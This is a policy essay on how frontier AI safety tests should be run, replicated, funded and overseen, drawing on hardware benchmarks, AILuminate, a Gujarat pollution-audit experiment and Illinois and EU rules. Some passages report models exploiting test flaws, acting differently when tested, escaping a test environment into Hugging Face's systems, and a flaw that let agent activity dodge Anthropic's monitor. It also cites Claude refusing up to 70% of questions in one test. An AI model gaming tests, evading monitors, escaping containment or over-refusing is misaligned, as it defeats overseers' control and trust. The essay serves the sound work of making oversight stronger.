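For a public capability test, the sponsor should publish the questions, prompts, scaffold, settings, number of runs and individual answers so that outsiders can rerun the full test. MLPerf participants similarly publish their code for rivals to inspect. Epoch AI already publishes close copies of its test code for several benchmarks and plans to link each result to the exact version of the code it used. The developer should also keep the tested model version available for a while after announcing the score. The TPC's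 60-day review period would be a reasonable minimum.

Someone other than the sponsor should also supply new questions at regular intervals, because rerunning the same questions, even perfectly, can't detect memorised answers. A body such as NIST could do this. Developers have little excuse for refusing these duties, since public scores are usually meant to persuade customers.

A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality as the first, should check a random sample of the records. If 5% of the answers have marking errors, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Requiring evaluators to publish everything would be dangerous for a test about biological weapons, and it would ruin a private test by putting its questions into training data.

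The second evaluator should also rerun a few tasks while the developer still offers the tested version. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, which leaves little time to arrange a rerun afterwards, so the contract should include one. The public report can then follow STREAM, with a redacted sample question and a signed statement from the second evaluator about what it checked.

Reading the logs is especially important when a safety test finds no dangerous skill. The logs can show whether the model tried and failed, refused to answer, or lost access to its tools partway through. Only trying and failing is evidence that the model lacks the skill.

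## What if a weak test favours the sponsor?

A model that tries a task and fails may still have the skill if the evaluator stopped it too early or gave it poor tools. The developer has little reason to complain about such a test, since a low score can let it release the model without extra safeguards.

Hardware rules mostly guard against inflated scores, so several of them would fail or work backwards in a test for danger.

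| Hardware rule | Effect in a test for dangerous skills |
|---|---|
| SPEC uses the median of three runs, or the slower of two | The rule would throw away the run that best shows what the model can do |
| SPEC's base score requires the same settings for a whole group of programs | The model would have to work without tools suited to the task |
| TPC auditors choose the more conservative reading of an ambiguous rule | The conservative reading is now the one that gives the higher score |
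| The TPC and SPEC ban benchmark specials | The ban would need to cover changes that lower the score without making the model safer |
| TPC members can challenge a test of another vendor's product if the tester made no good-faith effort to get its best performance | The rule carries over almost unchanged |

The TPC wrote the last rule for testers who have a reason to want a poor result, such as a vendor testing a rival's database. An AI version would require evaluators to make a good-faith effort to draw out a model's best performance, known as elicitation, by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions, enough time and several attempts.

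### A threshold of 50%

Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of 200 hacking tasks. The company's evaluator gives the model basic tools and a short time limit, and the model solves 70 tasks, or 35%. Sampling error is about 7 points either way, so the score looks safely below the threshold. A second evaluator gives the same model better tools and more time, and it solves 120 tasks, or 60%.

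Both evaluators counted correctly. The margin of error on the first score allows for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for the effect of the limits the evaluator set. The company could truthfully publish the 35%, but if it had commissioned both tests and published only that score, it would have been result shopping for a low score.

The number of attempts also matters, because a criminal can fail twice and still break into a network on the third attempt. If the model had an independent 35% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve about 73% of them at least once in three attempts. The gain would usually be smaller in practice because real models fail some tasks every time.

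The company could allow for weak testing by lowering its threshold to, say, 25%. That would work if better tools and more time added about 25 points to every model's score, but measured gains vary much more.

### How much effort changes the score

The best recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and mostly concern the limit on how many tokens a model may use before the evaluator stops it. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the testing firm Irregular gave models far higher limits than usual. Recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the typical limit. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

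Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI illustrates the danger with a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. On that trend, each doubling adds about 5 points, so the model would cross a 50% threshold at around 650 million tokens. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so a run of 650 million might cost about $130. The trend might flatten before then, but if it doesn't, that price would not deter many criminals.

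McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to up to 12 models and seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used three simple methods: raising the token limit, having the model summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up, and letting it submit more than one answer. They describe the gains as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve, because they did not adapt the methods to each benchmark.

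According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports on this research, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On AISI's hacking tasks, the latest models with 2.5 million tokens could succeed 80% of the time at jobs that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could succeed as often at jobs that take about 14 hours. A simulated attack on a company's network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

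Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. A company that keeps the same budget year after year, perhaps to make its results comparable, will therefore tend to understate the danger more with each new model.

Extra computing does not always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and less where it gets little feedback. In one version of the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, and in all the hacking tests, the evaluators told the model whether it had succeeded. A hacker can often tell whether an attack has worked, but somebody following a model's advice in a biology laboratory might have to wait weeks to find out.

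Better-known tools don't guarantee a higher score either. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with Claude Code and with METR's simple scaffold. GPT-5 did slightly worse with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's scaffold, though chance could explain the difference. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. An evaluator can therefore spend a lot of money without getting closer to the model's true ability, so a high cost is weak evidence that a test was thorough.

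### What evidence of effort looks like

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable weak elicitation "a measurement failure" and asks outside evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing. It also says they should report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

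Under these rules, the first evaluator in the example could say that the model solved 35% of the tasks with basic tools and a short time limit, but not that the model was below the 50% threshold.

OpenAI also wants reports to cover much the same details as STREAM, give the limits on time, tokens and attempts, and, where possible, estimate the cost of each success. If each attempt costs $10 and a model succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs about $200, so an attack can be affordable even when the model's score is low.

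A report should also break down the failures by cause. Suppose that 60 of the model's 130 failures in the first test happened because it ran out of time. With more time it might have solved none of those tasks or all of them, so its score could have been anywhere from 35% to 65%. Readers could see from this count that the test had not settled the question, and attackers would learn nothing useful from it. The report should count refusals and broken tasks in the same way.

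Evaluators have to check the successes as well, because a model may pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR disallowed runs that exploited such flaws, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so evaluators should report any signs of this.

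AISI goes further than OpenAI by asking evaluators to publish scores at several budgets, so readers can see whether scores have levelled off. This would be especially useful when a sponsor sets the budget, because a plateau is much better evidence that the evaluator stopped at a sensible point than the sponsor's assurance.

OpenAI's guidance has a weakness, because the sponsor is advising its own evaluators. OpenAI gives them private advice on elicitation and asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. METR's comparison, published three months earlier, suggests that Codex is not a dependable minimum, since GPT-5 did no better with it. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 made for Codex, and it thought some flaws in its own set-up might have limited the tool's performance. Even so, an evaluator that used only Codex could miss what the model can do with another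 scaffold.

Evaluators have good reason to use the developer's advice on elicitation, because the developer knows its model best, but they can't easily tell whether the advice is complete. METR based its risk assessment of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. An evaluator could rely less on the developer by also testing the model with its own set-up and publishing both scores.

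OpenAI also warns that an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate a risk, and says tests of safeguards should match what a credible attacker could do. This is sensible, but it lets a sponsor assume that attackers are poor or unskilled. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 75% on this point. The policy tied testing effort to attackers' resources, but gave too little detail about those resources. A report should include the attacker's assumed budget and skill so that readers can dispute those assumptions.

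Thorough testing carries its own risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testers had found its models acting beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests. A developer may therefore have a good reason to forbid part of a test, but any such restriction should be stated in the report.

### Would rivals object?

A company that shows a rival's model to be dangerous might delay that model's release and win some of the rival's customers. But a stricter test would soon apply to the company's own models too. Suppose the company would gain $30 million from the rival's delay and lose $100 million from a delay to its own next model. It would expect to profit from speaking up only if it put its chance of failing the stricter test below 30%. At 40%, for example, its expected loss would be $40 million, so it would keep quiet.

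Companies will probably be more willing to enforce agreed rules than to tighten them. A developer that ran a required test loses little by pointing out that a competitor skipped it. It has much less to gain from arguing that the whole industry gives its models too little time in tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to rival review in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings that August. They relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models.

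OpenAI and Anthropic each published criticism of the other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were worse than its own o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. Anthropic's tests found o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI also reported that Claude was the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

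That last result shows that a rival's test can be unintentionally weak. OpenAI's testers had found the test's conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, then replayed them to other models. Nobody had searched similarly for Claude's weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against sweeping conclusions, since each company knew its own models much better. Unfamiliar tests can also be too harsh. In one case, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic marker.

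The exchange was a poor test of whether rivals would object when it mattered, because the models were already public and a bad result could not delay a launch. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. The tests covered how models tended to behave in difficult situations and were not meant to measure the full threat. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

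Companies can still examine each other's public models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on its own models and on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But finding a dangerous skill matters most before release, when rivals normally have no access to the model.

### AILuminate

MLCommons' AILuminate is a shared safety test for competing developers. It sends a chatbot thousands of requests in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and counts the answers that break its rules. It measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, so a good grade is weak evidence of what the model could do if somebody got past its safeguards.

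The industry has a large part in running the benchmark. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe a working group that anyone could join and that made design decisions by consensus. Its members included employees of Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Intel, alongside academics and independent researchers. MLCommons' board also balances academia with small and large companies. For the first results, MLCommons chose models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest, while companies that sponsored the work "had the option to be included". A smaller sponsor that expected a poor grade could presumably stay out.

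In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans to offer testing as a service and turn the results into a simple risk label for buyers. Google and Microsoft would then be backing a label that could appear on their own products.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* reports that each language has 12,000 public test requests for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. MLCommons also keeps secret the exact mix of AI models that judges the answers, because a developer who knew it could use the same judge as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe model. But the online practice test uses that private judge, so a developer may still learn how it judges by practising. The paper also lists the risk that testing a model through its developer's own service sends the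 developer the secret requests.

The grade depends mostly on how a model compares with a reference, which is the second-best-scoring small model with fairly open weights. If the reference gives unacceptable answers to 1% of 12,000 requests, the grades are as follows.

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference's rate | 13 to 60 |
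| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference's rate | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate | 360 or more |

A relative scale gets stricter as small models improve. If the reference's rate fell to 0.4%, a model with a rate of 0.7% would drop from Good to Fair even though it hadn't changed. But because only the top grade has a fixed standard, "Good" describes how a model compares with current products, not whether its level of danger is acceptable.

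MLCommons designed the judge to avoid passing unsafe answers, even though this makes it wrongly fail many safe ones. That is the right way for a test to err when its sponsors want a low count of unsafe answers. The judge makes the same errors on the reference models, which cancels part of the effect on the grades, but Ghosh and colleagues admit that the remaining uncertainty can span more than one grade.

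The bigger problem is that the test does little to provoke unsafe answers. Each conversation consists of one request and one answer, and the paper says an expert attacker would get unsafe answers substantially more often. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval adapted its requests to the model it was attacking, and its success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A buyer should therefore read an AILuminate grade as a measure of how a chatbot handles fairly ordinary misuse. MLCommons has since released a draft benchmark that measures how much a model's safety declines under attack.

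AILuminate adapts the ban on benchmark specials to safety. Developers may not, for example, study the hazard categories and tune a model simply to refuse questions about them. They also can't advertise a grade for a system whose weights, instructions or safeguards differ from the version MLCommons tested. MLCommons relies on technical checks and periodic declarations from developers, and can ban an offender permanently.

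AILuminate's publicity rules are less well suited to safety. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that advertises its grade to give the language, the version of the test and the date it looked up the result. They also forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, including those from the public practice requests. This stops a developer from advertising the best of its practice runs, but, much like a DeWitt clause, it could also stop a researcher who runs the practice test on a company's model from publishing alarming answers. MLPerf lets outsiders publish their own scores if they label them "unverified", and AILuminate could do the same for researchers who have no stake in the model.

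## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

A developer that picks its own safety evaluator can hire one that gives up easily, and outsiders may never find out. If someone else chose and paid the evaluator, it would have less reason to please the developer. The best evidence that this arrangement works comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required some polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

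But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

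| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Repeat measurements | Not part of the system | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment, they also measured pollution at some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect a check. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

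Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, since audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of punishment by the regulator, made large cuts. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group, and drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

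### Four reforms at once

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from any one reform, because every plant in the new system got all the reforms at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately. They also expected some reforms to fail on their own. If a central fund paid but plants still chose their auditors, plants could keep picking lenient ones. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to do the work.

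Two comparisons give some evidence about the separate effects, but neither was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, after allowing for existing trends. Auditors also seemed to become more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise check.

Gujarat reformed its audits in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network the experimenters belong to. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new rules required auditors to be randomly assigned and their work to be double-checked. Those were only part of the package the experiment had tested. The researchers had raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment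 didn't test whether companies would pay into one.

AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in two important ways. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but a second evaluator may get a different score from the same model just by giving it better tools. And few governments have as much power over AI developers as the regulator in Gujarat had over plants, since it could cut off their water and electricity and had done so to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

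AI evaluators also do far fewer jobs than auditors. If each job has a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor with 15 jobs a year has about a 96% chance of facing at least one check, while an evaluator with five jobs has a 67% chance. About half of the evaluator's jobs would need checking to give it the same chance as the auditor.

### What Illinois requires

The first American law to require independent audits of AI developers leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

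The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to retain an auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The company can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the results. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also be a large customer of the developer, as Accenture is of Anthropic.

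The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of advanced models, but doesn't need a licence. The developer has to provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But it can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking, which could leave a second auditor with little to check.

The audit covers the company's compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it follows its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. Because each company sets its own danger thresholds, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a weak framework perfectly.

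The developer must publish a summary of the report and a copy with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too. A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

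Illinois already has part of what a common fund would need, because the Act charges each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering it. Lawmakers could extend that charge to cover auditors' fees and let the agency assign the auditors.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with testing models. Companies can choose to sign it as a way of meeting their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories appoint the evaluator, but Appendix 3.5 requires them to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes it.

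According to an online encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory doesn't need an external evaluator if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator to appoint. The second exemption could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time at specialised organisations that test the most advanced models. A developer can also affect whether it finds an evaluator, since a short deadline or a restrictive contract could deter good ones.

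Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code by then. In a statement published with the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission), the experts who led the chapter's drafting said they expected the rules for the riskiest models to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few companies, it would be practical for a public body to assign every evaluator.

### Five ways to arrange an evaluation

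Illinois and the EU both let the company choose. The table compares that arrangement with four others.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Access | Risk of capture | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company selects and pays | Company can find the right specialist | Simple to agree by contract | High, because the evaluator wants more work | Company pays, and may push the price too low | Fastest |
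| Company selects from an accredited list | List sets a minimum standard | Still depends on the contract, unless the law guarantees it | High, because the company can pick the most lenient name | Adds the cost of accreditation | Fast once the list exists |
| Common fund pays and outside body assigns | Body has to match specialists to tasks | Needs a law or binding agreement | Low for evaluators, but companies may try to influence the body | Companies share fees and repeat checks | Slow unless the body assigns evaluators early |
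| Government tests directly | Strong on secret weapons research, but hiring is hard | Strong with legal powers, weak without them | No fees, but political pressure | Taxpayers pay | Depends on staff numbers |
| Public grants support evaluators | Can draw on universities and small groups | Often limited to released models | Low from companies, but grant-makers set priorities | Taxpayers pay | Grants take time, but evaluators need no invitation |

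Letting the company choose its evaluator has advantages in a young field. An engineer who knows where a new model behaves strangely may also know the best person to investigate it, and the company and evaluator can sign a contract in days. The TPC has let sponsors choose their auditors for decades, but its auditors apply detailed rules and competitors can challenge the result. In most AI safety tests, a developer that chooses its evaluator faces neither detailed rules nor challenges from competitors.

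Accreditation is the most popular reform among American lawmakers. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organisations that developers hire for audits, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, according to DLA Piper (2026). California's new law also provides for official recognition of verifiers.

Gujarat's old system shows the risk of relying on accreditation alone. It certified auditors, limited their workload, required them to rotate and could revoke their certification, yet they still misreported more than a quarter of readings. A licence can keep out incompetent auditors, but a company can still choose the most lenient of the competent ones. AI evaluators may behave better than Gujarat's auditors because they publish some of their work and have public reputations to protect. An accrediting body could add to that pressure by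 repeating a random share of licensed evaluators' tests, which Gujarat's old system did not do.

### Levels of assurance

The independence an evaluation needs also depends on how readers will use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

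| Level | Length | Main evidence | Rough cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, with much taken on the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 | Auditor discloses conflicts |
| 2: moderate | Months | Internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | $1 million or more | Auditor has several clients, waiting periods for former employees and disclosed terms |
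| 3: high | Several years | Full access to models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Someone other than the audited company pays |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

A level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in a three-week test, that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily miss a skill that takes more effort to draw out, or anything the company hid on purpose. A level 2 auditor should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but isn't expected to catch sophisticated fraud. Level 4 audits are meant to be reliable even when a company is trying to deceive its auditors, and might one day help countries verify a treaty.

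The paper recommends level 1 for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible in January 2026, but said both might be ready during 2027 if companies and governments invested quickly. A level 2 audit could cost as much as the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation, so the penalty alone gives a company little financial reason to buy a thorough audit.

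Under this scheme, the audited company can keep paying until level 3. That seems backwards in one respect, because level 1 auditors depend most on what the company tells them and have the least evidence to contradict it. The false reports in Gujarat concerned simple measurements. The paper does call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay, and says it would be better to change before the industry grows much further.

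It also proposes that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they own. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for an evaluator that accepts less access. A body modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors would inspect AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

The paper also recommends that auditors avoid depending heavily on one client. In other industries, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees from one client. An evaluator that worked only for advanced AI developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15%, and there may be only 5 to 15 such developers. The paper acknowledges that AI may need a higher limit. Evaluators could also take on other work, as long as it doesn't include consulting for the companies they audit.

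### A common fund

Alternatives to payment by the audited company include payment by insurers or business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't choose among them, but it gives particular attention to insurers and regulators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a good reason to want an accurate report. But its loss is capped at the policy limit. Illinois counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. An insurer that had sold $500 million of cover would bear at most half of a $1 billion loss, and a smaller share of anything worse.

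A levy on developers, with an outside body assigning the evaluators, is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it looks affordable. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, every model gets a $450,000 audit, and a second evaluator repeats half of the audits at the same price. That would total $27 million a year, or $2.7 million per developer, which is about 0.5% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in Illinois and far less for the largest developers. Dividing the levy according to revenue would reduce the burden on smaller companies.

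The body that runs the fund would need to set the fee before the test and require publication whatever the result, as some economists propose for credit ratings. It would also need protection from the developers that finance it. If they could appoint its board, cut its budget or set its fees, they could regain much of the influence they had lost over individual evaluators.

The body that assigns evaluators could draw at random from those qualified in each subject, rather than from all of them, because an expert in computer security may know nothing about biological viruses. If three evaluators were qualified in biology, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite. Even that evaluator would have little to gain from leniency, since pleasing the developer wouldn't improve its chance of being drawn again.

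Developers will want some say over who sees their secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that countries have to agree to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI developer could have a similar right to object to an evaluator, but it should have to give a specific reason, such as a tie to a competitor. Otherwise, it could reject evaluators until it got the one it wanted.

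A more practical worry is that waiting for security checks and a contract after a model is finished could delay its release or leave too little time for testing. In Gujarat, the researchers allocated plants to auditors at the start of each year. An AI fund could assign evaluators in the same way and complete the checks and contracts before it knew which models would need testing.

### Competition law

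Rival developers can't design such a system however they like, because American and European competition laws restrict agreements between competitors. If developers jointly capped evaluators' fees, they could be accused of fixing prices as buyers. An agreement to use only certain evaluators might look like a boycott of the others. A promise to hold back models until they passed a shared test could be even harder to defend, because customers would have to wait for new products.

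Common technical rules are not illegal in themselves, and hardware vendors have written them together at the TPC and SPEC for decades. The EU code encourages AI developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, as long as any agreements comply with EU law. The legal risk grows when the rules affect prices, release dates or who can take part in the market.

A shared evaluator could also pass information between competitors, even accidentally. The people who learn one company's release date shouldn't also discuss a competitor's plans. Separate teams and reports would reduce this risk. If a public agency set fees, assignments and deadlines, rivals would also have less to agree among themselves, though a clear legal basis would still help.

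### Government testers

A government laboratory doesn't depend on a developer's fees and can use secret information that private evaluators never see, which is especially useful in tests of weapons knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that its American counterpart had far fewer resources.

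Hiring is the main obstacle. The leaders of the EU code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team carrying out the AI Act to 200. They credited the British institute's success to head-hunters, unusually high government salaries and fast recruitment. They thought many of the best candidates would go elsewhere unless the office adopted similar practices.

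Public testers also need legal powers. Anthropic could decline to submit a model to a British institute because taking part was voluntary. A government may have its own interests, such as attracting AI companies, using their models in its army or punishing a company it dislikes. Publishing the methods and results would help outsiders spot any resulting bias, but *Frontier AI Auditing* found that few governments published much about their tests.

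### Grants for independent evaluators

Public grants suit work that no single company has enough reason to pay for, such as building good tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains the problem with a simple model. A good benchmark helps customers, regulators and competing developers, but its producer receives only a fraction α of that value. The producer stops investing when spending another dollar would bring it only a dollar in return, even though society would still gain more than that.

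For example, suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a benchmark creates 2√*I* million dollars of value for everyone who uses it. The best investment for society is $1 million. A producer that captures 30% of the value will choose *I* to maximise 0.6√*I* − *I*, so it will invest only $90,000. A grant could make up the difference. The model doesn't estimate α, the share of the value that a real producer captures, and a developer that expected a benchmark to make its products look good might spend more than the model predicts.

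Esposito and Zhang also argue that a fixed benchmark becomes less useful as models improve, because the easy questions no longer distinguish between them. Writing harder questions requires scarce experts and costs more each time. A single grant for a new test would therefore soon lose much of its value, so they recommend continuing public investment and a protected supply of fresh questions.

Grants do less to give evaluators access, because even a well-funded university can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* suggests that someone should broker relationships between outside evaluators and AI companies. That might help when a company is willing, but evaluators would need a legal right of access when it refuses.

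### Evaluators inside the company

Even a fully independent evaluator can miss dangers that are visible only from inside the developer's offices. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one flaw METR found. Changing a single software setting could cause the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. Someone testing the model over the internet would have had little chance of finding this flaw.

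The paper makes a strong case for this kind of access. Evaluators can question staff, compare written policies with what people do, and follow up on surprises. They can also work on computers the company controls, so the company doesn't have to send sensitive material to an outside office. The paper recommends a continuous presence, access comparable to that of employees doing similar work, and detailed public reports at least every three months. Serious unresolved problems should go to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

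A company can still control the evidence during a visit. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI extended their visit from two days to six when the investigators had more questions. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

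Companies worry that evaluators will leak secrets or expose embarrassing failures. The paper suggests supervised access, confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor. It also mentions contracts that would let a company withdraw before publication. These contracts would have the same drawback as the silent exits METR allowed in its pilot.

Some of the paper's precedents for a permanent presence are American banks, nuclear power stations and meat plants, where the resident inspectors are government employees. The businesses don't choose them or negotiate their contracts. When an AI developer selects its own embedded evaluators, they work as closely with the company as resident inspectors do, but without that protection. An outside body could instead assign the evaluators and replace part of the team each year, so that newcomers could learn the company's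 systems from those who stayed. Senior American bank examiners must also wait a year before taking paid work from certain banks they have supervised. A similar rule would give AI evaluators less reason to write a friendly report in the hope of a job with the developer.
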